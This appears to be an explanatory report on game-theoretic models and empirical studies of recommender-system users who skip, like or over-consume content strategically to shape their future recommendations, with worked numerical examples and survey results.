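# Game-theoretic models of users who anticipate how a recommender learns from them

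## Why a user might choose today's content with tomorrow's recommendations in mind

A recommender system selects what a person sees or hears next from a large catalogue, usually based on what that person did before. People who know this can change their behavior to influence later recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) describes a Spotify listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song for fear that playing it through will fill later recommendations with songs like it. One participant in the study said that in everyday life they sometimes withheld the thumbs-up from a song they liked, because they might like only one kind of song by that artist and did not want a feed full of similar ones.

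Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to analyse the skipped song. The listener chooses how to behave, the company behind the recommender chooses a rule for responding, and the result for each depends on both choices. Researchers have built such models since about 2022, mainly to find out when a person gains by hiding or exaggerating a taste and how that affects a platform that assumes the behaviour reflects real tastes.

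### From clicks to a guess about taste

A recommender uses past observations of its users to predict what each user will engage with, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes. Spotify's help page, *understanding recommendations*, lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile", and notes that playing an artist may bring more songs by that artist. Most social media recommenders also rank a post by how similar users engaged with similar posts, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026). So one play of a song is evidence about the song, and it also makes the listener look a little more like other people who play such songs, whose other habits then influence what the listener is recommended.

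*Agentic AI* (2026) explains why platforms came to prefer implicit signals, which are traces of behaviour such as viewing time, over ratings and clicks. Implicit signals are far more plentiful, and they avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. They also record what people do rather than what they say, but this is an advantage only while people act without thinking about the recording.

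Some plays are poor evidence of a user's taste even when the user isn't trying to influence the recommender. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes how complaints, some from people who shared an account, led the company to add a button that reduces a playlist's influence on recommendations. More recently, Chen's *Spotify can now exclude your kids' music taste from recommendations* (September 2026) reported a setting for parents, and Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) covered a feature that lets eligible subscribers describe what they want to hear.

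The strategic listener is a harder case because the play or skip is deliberate. Developers commonly assume that a user's reaction to an item depends on the user and the item, and would be the same whatever algorithm had selected it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call such behaviour *exogenous*. If the assumption holds, YouTube can attribute a skip to the video itself, since the same person would have skipped it under any other recommender. The guilty-pleasure listener breaks the assumption. They like a song just as much on a streaming service as on the radio, but they finish it only on the radio, where listening doesn't affect later recommendations.

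A platform cannot tell from a log of skips whether users were bored or were avoiding content that might influence their future recommendations. Switching to another signal may help only temporarily. Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook noticing that people ration their likes and turning to scrolling speed, which people do not think to manage. This works until users hear about it and start to manage that too.

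### Myopic and strategic users

A *myopic user* (called "naive" in some papers) chooses the content they like best now and ignores the effect on later recommendations. A *strategic user* also considers that effect. *Honest consumption* means consuming exactly what one likes, as a myopic user does, and a *distortion* is any departure from it made to influence the recommender. If honest consumption also brings the best recommendations, a strategic user has no reason to distort and behaves like a myopic one.

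Someone who watches junk but wishes they watched documentaries has conflicting preferences. Cen and colleagues treat this as separate from strategic behaviour, since inner conflict is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A listener who skips a song to influence later recommendations may like the song and feel no conflict about liking it.

To write the strategic user's problem down, let *b* stand for a behaviour toward the item now on offer, such as playing it, skipping it or playing it and pressing "like". Let *u(b)* be the enjoyment it brings at once, and *W(b)* the value of the recommendations the user expects to follow from it. The strategic user chooses *b* to make

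*u(b) + γ W(b)*

as large as possible. The number γ is the *discount factor*. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each step into the future by the same proportion, so that enjoyment one step away counts γ times its face value, two steps away γ² times, and so on. With γ at 0 the second term vanishes and the user is myopic. With γ at 0.9 a steady enjoyment of 1 per step, continued forever, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and for that reason people describe such a user as looking roughly ten steps ahead. This figure is the *effective horizon*.

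Papers differ in how they model patience. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) splits the interaction into an early phase and a later one, and multiplies the user's enjoyment of the later phase by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the user's discount factor. This multiplier is the discounted sum of one unit of enjoyment per period, starting in the next period. The main example sets it to 2, so the later phase counts twice as much as the early one.

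Cen, Ilyas and Mądry don't use discounting. Their strategic user maximises the long-run payoff, once the platform's estimate of the user has settled. They argue that people think about how platforms use their data without much regard for when the consequences arrive. In a model with discounting, a platform could discourage users from distorting their behaviour by waiting a few months before using new data, because users would give little weight to such distant consequences. This delay has no effect in the long-run model. Someone skipping a song probably makes neither calculation, but discounting is convenient for small examples because it represents a user's patience with a single number.

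### A two-day example

In an example from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues' 2024 study, Instagram offers a cat video to a user who would enjoy it but likes many other kinds of video better. The user believes that showing interest will bring only cat videos from then on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching the video is worth 3 today and skipping it is worth 0, and that tomorrow an all-cat feed is worth 2 and a mixed feed is worth 8.

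| Choice today | Enjoyment today | Tomorrow's feed | Total if γ = 0 | Total if γ = 0.3 | Total if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Skip | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

Watching yields 3 + 2γ and skipping yields 8γ, so skipping is better when 6γ > 3, or when the discount factor γ is above one half. Myopic and mildly patient users therefore watch the video. More patient users skip it even though they would have liked it, and the platform wrongly records that they dislike cats. On the second day, every user chooses according to their true preferences because there are no later recommendations to influence.

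Skipping is less worthwhile if it takes effort or if the user doubts that watching will change the feed. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry subtract a penalty for the effort of departing from honest behaviour. If skipping takes effort worth 1, the threshold for γ rises from one half to two thirds. Doubt also raises the threshold. A user who puts only a 50% chance on the all-cat feed expects to lose 3 tomorrow by watching, and with γ below 1 that loss never outweighs the 3 gained today.

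A user's beliefs about the algorithm matter as much as their patience. If the same person thinks that Instagram counts likes and ignores viewing time, they can watch the video without liking it, for a payoff of 3 + 8γ, or 10.2 at γ = 0.9. Withholding the like distorts their record without reducing their enjoyment of the video. In the 2024 model, the platform's actual method doesn't affect the choice, because the user acts on a belief about it. Two people with identical tastes may leave quite different records if they hold different beliefs about the algorithm.

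Thinking about tomorrow's recommendations can also lead users to choose things they dislike. Suppose listening to a weak song by a good band lowers a user's utility by 1 today, but giving it a thumbs-up raises the value of tomorrow's playlist from 5 to 8. Doing so is worthwhile when the discounted gain, 3γ, exceeds 1. A participant in the same study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they said they hated, hoping to get more punk.

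### Who commits first

So far the platform's rule has been fixed, and the user has worked around it. In a full game the platform also chooses its rule, and the order of choosing matters. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) responds to it. The leader can't revise its choice after seeing the response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that is best for it, given that the follower will respond as well as it can.

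In most models of recommendation, the platform is the leader. It commits to a *recommendation policy*, the rule that turns a user's observed behaviour into what comes next, and the user then decides how to behave under it. This order is fairly natural because a company runs one policy for millions of people, and no single person's skip will change it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also assume that the user knows the policy perfectly, which they admit is a strong assumption. They expect the effects they find to get worse when users understand the platform less well, but they do not study that case.

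A platform that commits to its policy first may still fail to anticipate strategic behaviour. Haupt and colleagues solve their game both for a platform that anticipates such behaviour and for one that takes it at face value. They call the second outcome a *naive platform equilibrium*. In it, users respond as well as they can to the policy, and the policy is the best one for the honest users the platform wrongly believes it has. This outcome can be stable because the platform's data match its beliefs about its users, so it has no reason to revise them.

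Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, reverses the order, so that users lead by settling into patterns of engagement and the algorithm responds to the patterns it observes. The model also requires that no type of user would prefer a different pattern given everyone else's, because what the algorithm infers from one person's behaviour depends on how the others behave. Shirali justifies the reversal by arguing that modern systems have enough behavioural data to infer how users act. Both orders seem defensible, on different time scales. Within one evening the policy is fixed and the user adapts to it, whereas over months of retraining the platform adapts to users' existing habits.

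### When honesty stops paying

A user can benefit from distorting their choices, such as by skipping a song they like, only if the platform cannot represent every taste, has too little data to learn theirs, or is optimized for something other than their enjoyment. Otherwise, the user misses a good song and gets no better recommendations in return.

During the *cold start*, when the platform knows little about a user and shows varied content to learn more, the user may exaggerate their preferences to avoid being mistaken for a different kind of user. Haupt and colleagues find that this happens even when the platform and the user have exactly the same goals. If the platform's model is too coarse, sorting users only into horror fans, comedy fans and people who will watch anything, a horror fan who enjoys a few comedies may get better recommendations by skipping the comedies. In an example from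 Shirali, a platform that pursues engagement may keep recommending a gripping singer to someone who wanted calm music to work to, until that person starts turning down songs they like.

The guilty-pleasure song fits all three descriptions, so the skip alone does not reveal which fault provoked it.

### Why this is not like applying for a loan

An older line of research, strategic classification, also studies people who adapt to an algorithm. For example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number for admissions, parents could buy books nobody reads. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" may alter their own attributes, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1,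 so the Contestant will make any alteration that secures acceptance and costs less than 2, whether or not they deserve to be accepted.

Applicants for a loan or a school place all want to be accepted, but viewers don't all want the same feed. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) distinguishes predictions *about* people, as in lending and hiring, from predictions *for* them, as in search and recommendation, where correct predictions serve both the users and the system. Lenders worry that applicants will game a published rule, but a system whose users want correct predictions gains by explaining its model clearly, because their adjustments then help it. This argument assumes that the users' and system's interests are aligned, which may not be true of a platform that maximises engagement.

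Even that broader framework concerns a single prediction, in which a person adjusts their features and the system classifies them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues distinguish their own setting because a recommender's users return repeatedly, knowing that today's actions are training data for tomorrow's selection. The users' sacrifice also differs, since parents can buy the books and otherwise live as before, while a listener who skips a song misses hearing it. A school place is worth buying many books for, but it is less obvious that anyone would give up a song they like for a somewhat better playlist.

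## Whether real users do this

Researchers can only guess how much a person likes a song from what they do with it, so they can't easily tell when someone skips a song they enjoy. In a 2024 study, Cen and colleagues got around this by playing people random songs on a custom music player and changing only what the listeners believed about its algorithm. As far as they know, nobody had measured such behaviour in a large experiment before, although several researchers had asked people about it.

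### The music-player experiment

A myopic user responds only to the song that is playing, while a strategic user's behaviour also depends on their beliefs about how the algorithm works and whether any recommendations will follow. So if people hear the same kind of songs but behave differently when either belief changes, at least some of them are not myopic.

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people through an online panel. They dropped 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, which left 657. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions, drawn at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, but nothing they did affected which song came next.

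At the start, half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like, and that a short survey would follow. In the first session, everyone had instructions to use the player as they would Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, some participants saw the same instructions again, some read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the rest read that it would give more weight to *dwell time*, the time they spent on each song. The two study descriptions and three sets of second-session instructions made six groups, a 3-by-2 design.

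What people were told about the algorithm made a large difference to how often they rated songs. People in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and people in the "dwell" group only 6.4. Those who were told nothing new about the algorithm fell in between. Compared with them, and after adjusting for behaviour in the first session, the likes group gave 2.9 more ratings and the dwell group 3.0 fewer. The drop in the dwell group is the more interesting result, because its instructions never mentioned likes. It suggests that people normally press "like" partly because they assume the algorithm uses their likes, and that they press it less often when they think it doesn't.

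Dwell time itself changed less. Someone using dwell time to influence the recommender would stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would make dwell times more varied but not necessarily change the average. Dwell times became more varied in the dwell group and less varied in the likes group, but neither change was statistically significant after Cen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

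People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and back. They also spent less time on each song. People who skip more hear more songs in a session of fixed length and have more to rate, so Cen and colleagues also counted ratings per song, and reached the same conclusions. They think these participants were hurrying through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from, instead of enjoying the ones they liked.

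That hurrying through songs is the closest thing in the experiment to a real sacrifice, because cutting a good song short means losing some enjoyment. Pressing "like" takes almost no effort, and a person who presses it more often on songs they do like is still reporting their taste truthfully. Since the participants' true tastes are unknown, we can't tell from the data how many of the extra likes and skips misrepresented what someone thought of a song.

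### A result the model did not predict

According to the model, what the algorithm tracks should matter only to people who expect recommendations from it. A participant who expects a survey and no recommendations has no reason to care whether the algorithm counts likes. What participants were told about the algorithm should therefore have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind on any of their five measures.

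They suggest that participants acted out of habit. People may assume from experience that likes matter most, and press "like" more often whenever they want better recommendations, whatever they have just read. Habit might also lead people to adapt their behavior to an algorithm that won't benefit them. Another explanation, which gives the theory less support, is that participants in the survey group were trying to help the researchers. They would have thought the researchers wanted to learn what people like, and the instructions told them how to make their opinions count. They would then have been responding to the algorithm without trying to influence their own recommendations. The interaction may also exist but have been too small to detect with about 110 people in each group.

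Helpfulness is a version of a familiar problem in experiments called *experimenter demand*, which is the tendency of participants to do what they think the researchers want. Telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes is a fairly broad hint. Cen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that demand can't explain everything:

- Each participant saw only one description of the study, which gave no hint about which behaviours the researchers were recording, and yet the promise of recommendations changed all five measures.
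- People changed behaviours that their instructions did not mention, such as the use of likes in the dwell group.
- Younger and older participants responded to the same promise in different ways.

These arguments are good when applied to the promise of recommendations but weaker when applied to the account of the algorithm. Someone who reads that dwell time now matters more could easily conclude that the researchers care less about likes. Cen and colleagues also cite the less varied dwell times in the likes group as an unmentioned behaviour that changed, but this change was not significant after correction. The two descriptions of the study also differed in more than the time horizon. One group thought it was testing a music-discovery algorithm and would have to give feedback on the results, which might make people click around more even if they didn't care about getting better songs.

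Some differences between participants fit the theory quite well. The table gives the average number of extra actions participants took because they were promised recommendations.

| Extra actions per person | Everyone | Under 35 | Over 35 | Frequent Spotify users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Skips within five seconds | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
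| Clicks on other controls | 6.9 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

Contrary to what Cen and colleagues expected, younger participants weren't more strategic than older ones. Younger participants mostly skipped faster, while older ones seemed to rate more songs and use the controls more, but only the difference in skipping was statistically significant. People who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week responded more strongly than people who rarely did, as one would expect if they care more about good recommendations. Between these two groups, only the difference in likes and dislikes was significant, partly because just 200 participants were infrequent users.

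### What people report about their own feeds

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. About 47% of the answers clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest were ambiguous. The 47% is uncertain because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The figure is also less reliable because the question gave examples of the behaviour and came straight after an experiment on the same subject.

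The answers are more informative than the percentage. One person leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more recommendations from its genre. Another clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike and "dislike" on ones they enjoy, and leaves videos playing in an empty room so that the algorithm can't work out their tastes. Several keep separate accounts or use private browsing. Some of these habits improve a platform's data, as when someone opens a friend's link in a second account to keep the friend's taste out of their own record.

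Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They analysed the 100 complete responses out of 118. About 60% of respondents said they did something to influence their future feed. Common methods were watching more of what they wanted to see (21%) and using likes, follows and similar buttons (17%). One respondent watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end even when the videos were boring, and made sure to close the app on a video from a "wrong" one. Another liked animal and comedy videos they didn't much care for whenever their feed became too dark.

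A different question in the same survey comes closer to measuring distortion. Haupt and colleagues asked whether people would use TikTok differently if it had a private mode that kept no record of what they watched, which amounts to asking whether they would watch other things if watching had no consequences. Fifty-nine people would change nothing, including 14 who didn't want their feed to become less personal. About 30% would change. Ten people would watch videos they didn't want associated with them, such as embarrassing ones, nine would watch things they now avoid for fear of clogging their feed, and nine would explore new topics. Only the last two reasons have much to do with recommendations, so perhaps 18 people in 100 were holding back for the reason the models describe. That is far fewer than 60, although the question may not have prompted people to mention videos they watch without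 liking them.

The sample was small, entirely American and more than 80% white, and about half of the respondents were between 40 and 69, much older than TikTok's usual audience. Haupt and colleagues avoided the word "strategize" in the survey, but they designed the earlier questions to get people thinking about how the algorithm categorises them, which may have increased the number who said that they influence it. They intended the survey mainly to inform their model of how users behave when a platform is still learning about them.

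Two later surveys found similar numbers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked 591 people about TikTok, Netflix or both. Around nine in ten knew that these platforms use past behaviour to choose recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports a survey of 100 people about social media, streaming and music platforms. Ninety-two of them thought that their actions affected their own recommendations.

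| Survey | Respondents | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Music-player participants | "Talking" to an algorithm or "hiding" things from it | about 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 TikTok users | Acting to influence the feed | about 60% |
| Peng and colleagues | 234 TikTok users | Rating content to see more or less like it | 53% |
| Peng and colleagues | 234 TikTok users | Scrolling faster or changing other behaviour after unwanted content | 51% |
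| Peng and colleagues | 392 Netflix users | Rating content to see more or less like it | 54% |
| Peng and colleagues | 392 Netflix users | Scrolling faster or changing other behaviour after unwanted content | 31% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | 100 users of various platforms | Ever interacting with an item to get more of it | 68% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | 100 users of various platforms | Ever avoiding an item to get less of it | 62% |

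Most of these questions measure something milder than distortion. The survey by Peng and colleagues counts Netflix viewers as strategic if they give a thumbs-up to a series they love because they want more like it, even though that rating is honest. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* counts people who have done this even once. The surveys show that many people think about the algorithm when they press a button, but they provide little evidence of how often people give up something they would have enjoyed.

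People also have other reasons for misleading a platform. In the survey by Peng and colleagues, 11% of TikTok users and 7% of Netflix users said they sometimes watched or liked things they didn't particularly like, to be polite or to support whoever made them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reports that 32 people had acted to change what others saw.

Asking simulated users is a poor substitute for asking real ones. Peng and colleagues put the same questions to "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Over 99% of the twins answered that they rated things on Netflix to influence their recommendations, compared with 54% of the humans.

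### Folk theories of the algorithm

Users have to guess how a recommender works, and researchers call these informal guesses *folk theories*. Haupt and colleagues tested some of these theories by asking people which videos they would watch to change their feed in a particular way. To get more sports, most respondents chose videos about beard-cutting and weight loss. To get less make-up content, they chose American football and weightlifting. More than half explained their choices in terms of what men and women typically watch. They seemed to think the algorithm sorts people into types, so that looking more like a typical man would bring more sports.

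Interviews give a fuller picture of such theories. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) mentions two earlier studies of TikTok users. Researchers interviewed 24 people about how recommendations relate to their sense of self in one, and 15 people about their theories of the algorithm in the other. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu. They describe what they call *intentional implicit feedback*. A platform treats a fast swipe as a by-product of watching, but the user may have meant it as a message.

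Twenty of the 34 ignored posts or swiped past them for this purpose, 19 searched for new topics, 14 clicked on posts deliberately, and 12 stopped using the app for a while or switched to another. Only four mentioned adjusting how long they stayed on a post, and two mentioned likes. In the surveys, by contrast, about half of the respondents said they rated things to influence the algorithm. It is easier to tick a box than to bring something up in conversation, and the platforms differ, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is real.

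Many of the people interviewed wanted variety, and eighteen tried to make their feeds less repetitive, often by searching for something new. One spent longer on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on badminton, an interest the platform had already detected. He may have held back on badminton to improve his later feed, or he may just have had enough of it. Cen and colleagues admit that their model leaves out the desire for varied recommendations, since it adds up the enjoyment of separate items.

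Attempts to steer the feed often worked badly. One woman searched for exam centres and received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had lost interest in a Japanese cartoon series, but her feed stayed full of it even after she searched for a different one. One participant talked loudly about certain topics near the phone, hoping the app would overhear. Three people turned personalisation off, but all eventually turned it back on because the feed had become much less interesting.

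The folk theories are at least right that behaviour matters. *WhichTok?* (2026) summarises *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) as finding that likes, followed accounts, location and language all influence the feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with TikTok accounts they controlled and concluded that users may struggle to get rid of content they no longer want. Marking a video "Not interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok buries this option in its interface, so some people may swipe strategically because they have never found it.

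TikTok offers explanations for its recommendations, but *WhichTok?* cites 2024 research showing that these often have nothing to do with what the user did, so users have little evidence for correcting their theories of how the recommender works. This is a problem for models that assume the user knows the platform's policy, because a person with a mistaken theory can skip videos they like for months without any benefit.

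### How much of this there is on a real platform

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect most users to pick whatever they like best at the time. They write that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They expect it much more often from creators and sellers, who depend on the platform for an audience or an income. The three researchers work at Google, but they don't present data for these expectations.

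Part of the disagreement is over what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues discuss a listener who picks a song they don't much like in order to get more by the same artist. In this report's terms, that listener is a strategic user. Boutilier and colleagues call the behavior planning, and consider it non-strategic as long as the listener thinks the system follows a fixed rule or is trying to serve them. They would call it strategic if the listener were trying to resist a system they believed was pushing certain content regardless of what users want. By that definition, most of the participants described above were not behaving strategically, so the evidence contradicts Boutilier and colleagues less directly than it seems to.

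They also think that users understand very little of the whole system and will rarely work out its equilibrium, the state in which everyone is responding as well as they can to everyone else. The experiment by Cen and colleagues does not contradict this. It showed that people respond to a simple statement about what an algorithm tracks. Responding to such a statement is much easier than predicting how a platform will respond to a whole population of strategic users, as the users in some of the models do.

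Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is on a live platform. The participants in the music-player experiment knew they were in a study, listened for ten minutes, and read a plain statement of what the algorithm would track, which real platforms seldom provide. The effect could be larger in everyday use, where months of recommendations are at stake, or smaller, because most people probably aren't thinking about the algorithm as they scroll. Cen and colleagues expect it to be larger on TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm, but they didn't test this. Their results are also averages, so they can't show how many people changed their behaviour, and opposite reactions would cancel out. Because the songs were random, the experiment also can't show whether anyone's efforts would have improved their recommendations. The later studies described here are surveys, interviews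 and audits of the algorithm, and they don't settle these questions.

The size of this effect matters because platforms choose between algorithms by comparing how people behave under each. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more clicks. The company would normally conclude that users prefer it, but users might be clicking more because they dislike what they see and are trying to change it. If a sentence of instructions can nearly double the number of ratings, a small change to an app's design might also alter behaviour without changing what people like.

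A platform could get closer to an answer by giving a randomly chosen group of users a private mode and checking whether they watch different things in it. It would still have to separate users who were protecting their recommendations from those who were embarrassed. In the survey by Haupt and colleagues, about as many people mentioned embarrassing or risky content as worried about clogging their feed.

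## Exaggerated tastes when the platform has seen little of the user

During the cold start, users may exaggerate their tastes even on a platform that shares their goals. In Haupt and colleagues' model, they watch extra videos of the kind they like or avoid the videos that everybody watches. The exaggeration can be nearly harmless or leave everyone worse off, depending on what the platform infers from their behavior.

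### The cold-start game

The platform commits to a recommendation policy that users know, then shows each new user random items of several types. Users can influence the platform only during this initial phase, called the cold start. The platform sees only how many items of each type the user watches, then picks one type and recommends it from then on. In the paper's illustration, the user plans to watch 30% of the items about American football, 50% of those about dogs and 10% of those about the Kardashians. The user ends up watching 10, 50 and 3 items of these types, respectively, and the platform picks dogs.

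For each content type *j*, the exposure *p_j* is how often the cold start shows it, the taste *θ_j* is the share of its items that the user likes, and *a_j* is the share that the user chooses to consume. An honest user sets *a_j* equal to *θ_j* for every type.

Consuming an item is worth 1 if the user likes it and −1 if they don't, and skipping it is worth 0. Someone who consumes less of a type than they like can pick only items they enjoy, which gives them *a_j*. Someone who consumes more than they like gets *θ_j* from the good items and loses *a_j − θ_j* on the rest, which leaves *2θ_j − a_j*. A single formula covers both cases, so the expected payoff from the cold start is

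*the sum over all types j of p_j (2 min(θ_j, a_j) − a_j).*

Honest consumption maximizes this. Consuming one percentage point too much of a type reduces it by exactly as much as consuming one point too little.

The later payoff is *w θ_x*, where *x* is the type that the platform recommends and *w* = δ/(1 − δ) is the weight that a user with discount factor δ puts on the later phase. The effective horizon is *w* + 1, so a user with *w* = 1.8 looks about 2.8 steps ahead.

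The number of type-*j* items a user consumes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *p_j a_j*, which describes how often something happens when it has many opportunities to happen and each one is unlikely. The examples below use only the probability that a user consumes nothing of type *j*, which is *e* to the power −*p_j a_j*. If a type makes up a third of the cold start and the user consumes all of it, this probability is still 72%. The exposures add up to at most 1, so a user consumes at most one item on average in the whole cold start. This is far less than the 63 plays in the illustration and makes the platform's job very hard.

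The platform's payoff is the sum of the same two terms. It sells no advertising and gains nothing from keeping people watching. This separates the model from most economic models of signalling, in which someone reveals private information by doing something that would otherwise be against their interest. In Michael Spence's classic account of the job market, able workers buy education to distinguish themselves from less able workers who would like to pass for able. Users in this model don't want to pass for anyone else, and they make a sacrifice to send a clearer signal only because the channel is noisy.

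### What the platform believes about its data

In a Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, the platform knows the true tastes in the population and how each kind of user would respond to any policy. It chooses the policy with the highest average payoff given those responses.

In a naive platform equilibrium, users respond as well as they can to a platform that assumes they behave honestly, and the platform's data must match what honest users with the tastes it infers would produce. An honest user consumes exactly the share they like, so the platform treats every consumption rate as a taste. If a group consumes everything of some type, the platform concludes that the group likes all of it. Nothing in the cold-start data can contradict this, and the model ends before the platform can learn from how people react to the later recommendations.

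On average, users do at least as well in a Stackelberg equilibrium as in a naive one. A platform that understood its users could always choose the naive platform's policy and get the same response from them, so it would choose a different policy only if that were at least as good. But the platform would have to know people's true tastes, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that many platforms have little data unaffected by strategic behaviour.

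### Watching everything of one's own type

Suppose users fall into two groups, and each group likes 90% of its own type of video and none of the other's. The minority makes up 30% of users. Each type fills a third of the cold start, videos nobody watches fill the rest, and *w* is 1.8. These numbers are invented, but the formulas come from Haupt and colleagues.

The platform can tell which group a user belongs to once they have watched a video, since only one group watches each type. It cannot tell for users with blank records. An honest user of either group watches 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 videos on average and leaves a blank record 74% of the time. Blank records therefore come from the two groups in proportion to their size, and the platform does best by showing all of these users the majority's type.

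An honest minority user gets 0.3 from the cold start. They have a 25.9% chance of leaving some record and so getting their own type later, which adds 1.8 × 0.9 × 0.259 = 0.420, for a total of 0.720.

If the same person watches every video of their type, including the 10% they dislike, they get 1/3 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.267 from the cold start. The chance of leaving a record rises to 28.3%, which makes the later phase worth 0.459 and brings the total to 0.726. Over-consumption therefore loses them 0.033 in the cold start and gains them 0.039 later, a small net benefit. The net benefit is positive only when *w* is above about 1.5, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.6.

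When the whole minority does this, the naive platform wrongly concludes that the minority likes every video of its type. The mistake does no harm, because the platform's existing policy is also the best one for a minority with those tastes. Majority users are unaffected, and minority users are slightly better off than they would be if everyone were honest. Some TikTok users in the survey described behaving this way when they said they finished boring videos from the "correct" category.

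The incentive to exaggerate depends heavily on how little the platform has seen. If the cold start were twice as long, doubling both the expected plays and the loss from distorting, the threshold would rise to about 2.0 and a user with *w* = 1.8 would be honest. With a cold start ten times as long, in which an honest user would watch three videos of their own type on average, the threshold would be about 22. Extra data quickly makes a blank record so unlikely that it isn't worth watching bad videos to avoid one. But people may use a real service for years, so the later phase could easily be worth much more than 1.8 steps.

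### Why the smaller group has more to prove

Majority users in this example consume honestly no matter how patient they are, because the platform shows majority content to anyone it can't identify. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies this inequality in a model without strategic behaviour. The platform receives a noisy measurement of each user's type and shows them the content they are most likely to like. A user gets 1 if the platform guesses correctly and 0 otherwise.

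The results below come from applying Haupt's decision rule for bell-shaped errors to a minority of 30%. The size of the error is its standard deviation divided by the distance between the two groups.

| Size of error | Minority users shown their own type | Majority users shown their own type | Minority content as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 92% | 27% |
| 1 | 36% | 91% | 17% |
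| 2 | 7% | 97% | 4% |

As its measurements get worse, the platform relies more on the fact that most users belong to the majority. Minority users suffer nearly all the harm, and majority users can gain when the platform stops trying to tell people apart. Haupt proves that when errors are symmetric, meaning that members of each group are equally likely to be mistaken for members of the other, the share of minority content never exceeds the minority's share of the population.

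Lopsided errors can reverse this. For example, a measurement might give one reading for every minority user and an equal number of majority users, and a different reading for everyone else. A user with the first reading is equally likely to belong to either group, so the platform does no worse by showing them minority content. If the minority is 30% of users, minority content would then make up 60% of recommendations. Haupt shows that no pattern of errors can raise minority content above twice the minority's share of users.

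The 2025 paper takes the errors as given. *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (Haupt, 2025) suggests that errors might differ between groups because users take costly actions to make their tastes easier to infer. Minority users have more reason to do this, and if they succeed, the platform may measure their tastes more accurately than the majority's.

### Why patience makes honesty fail

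Haupt and colleagues prove that if users are patient enough, honest consumption by everybody is not a naive platform equilibrium. The theorem needs some conditions:

- The best policy for honest users recommends at least two types of content.
- No user is exactly indifferent between the types that it recommends.
- Every taste lies strictly between 0 and 1, so nobody likes all or none of any type.

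To see why, suppose that everyone is honest. The platform's best policy then depends on users' tastes but not on their discount factor, δ. Since this policy responds to what users consume, some user can raise their chance of getting their favourite type by giving up another type, *j*, completely. They lose at most *θ_j* during the cold start and gain *C*δ/(1 − δ), where *C* is fixed. This gain grows without limit as δ approaches 1, and it exceeds the loss whenever δ is above *θ_j*/(*C* + *θ_j*), so honesty is not an equilibrium for such δ.

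The theorem guarantees only that someone will distort. Not every group has to, and Haupt and colleagues point out that the majority may lose more from distorting than it gains. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the distortion will be or whether it will hurt anyone. The over-consumption above raised a consumption rate from 90% to 100% and made no one's recommendations worse. Distortion does much more harm when people hide a taste that both groups share.

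### Avoiding what everyone likes

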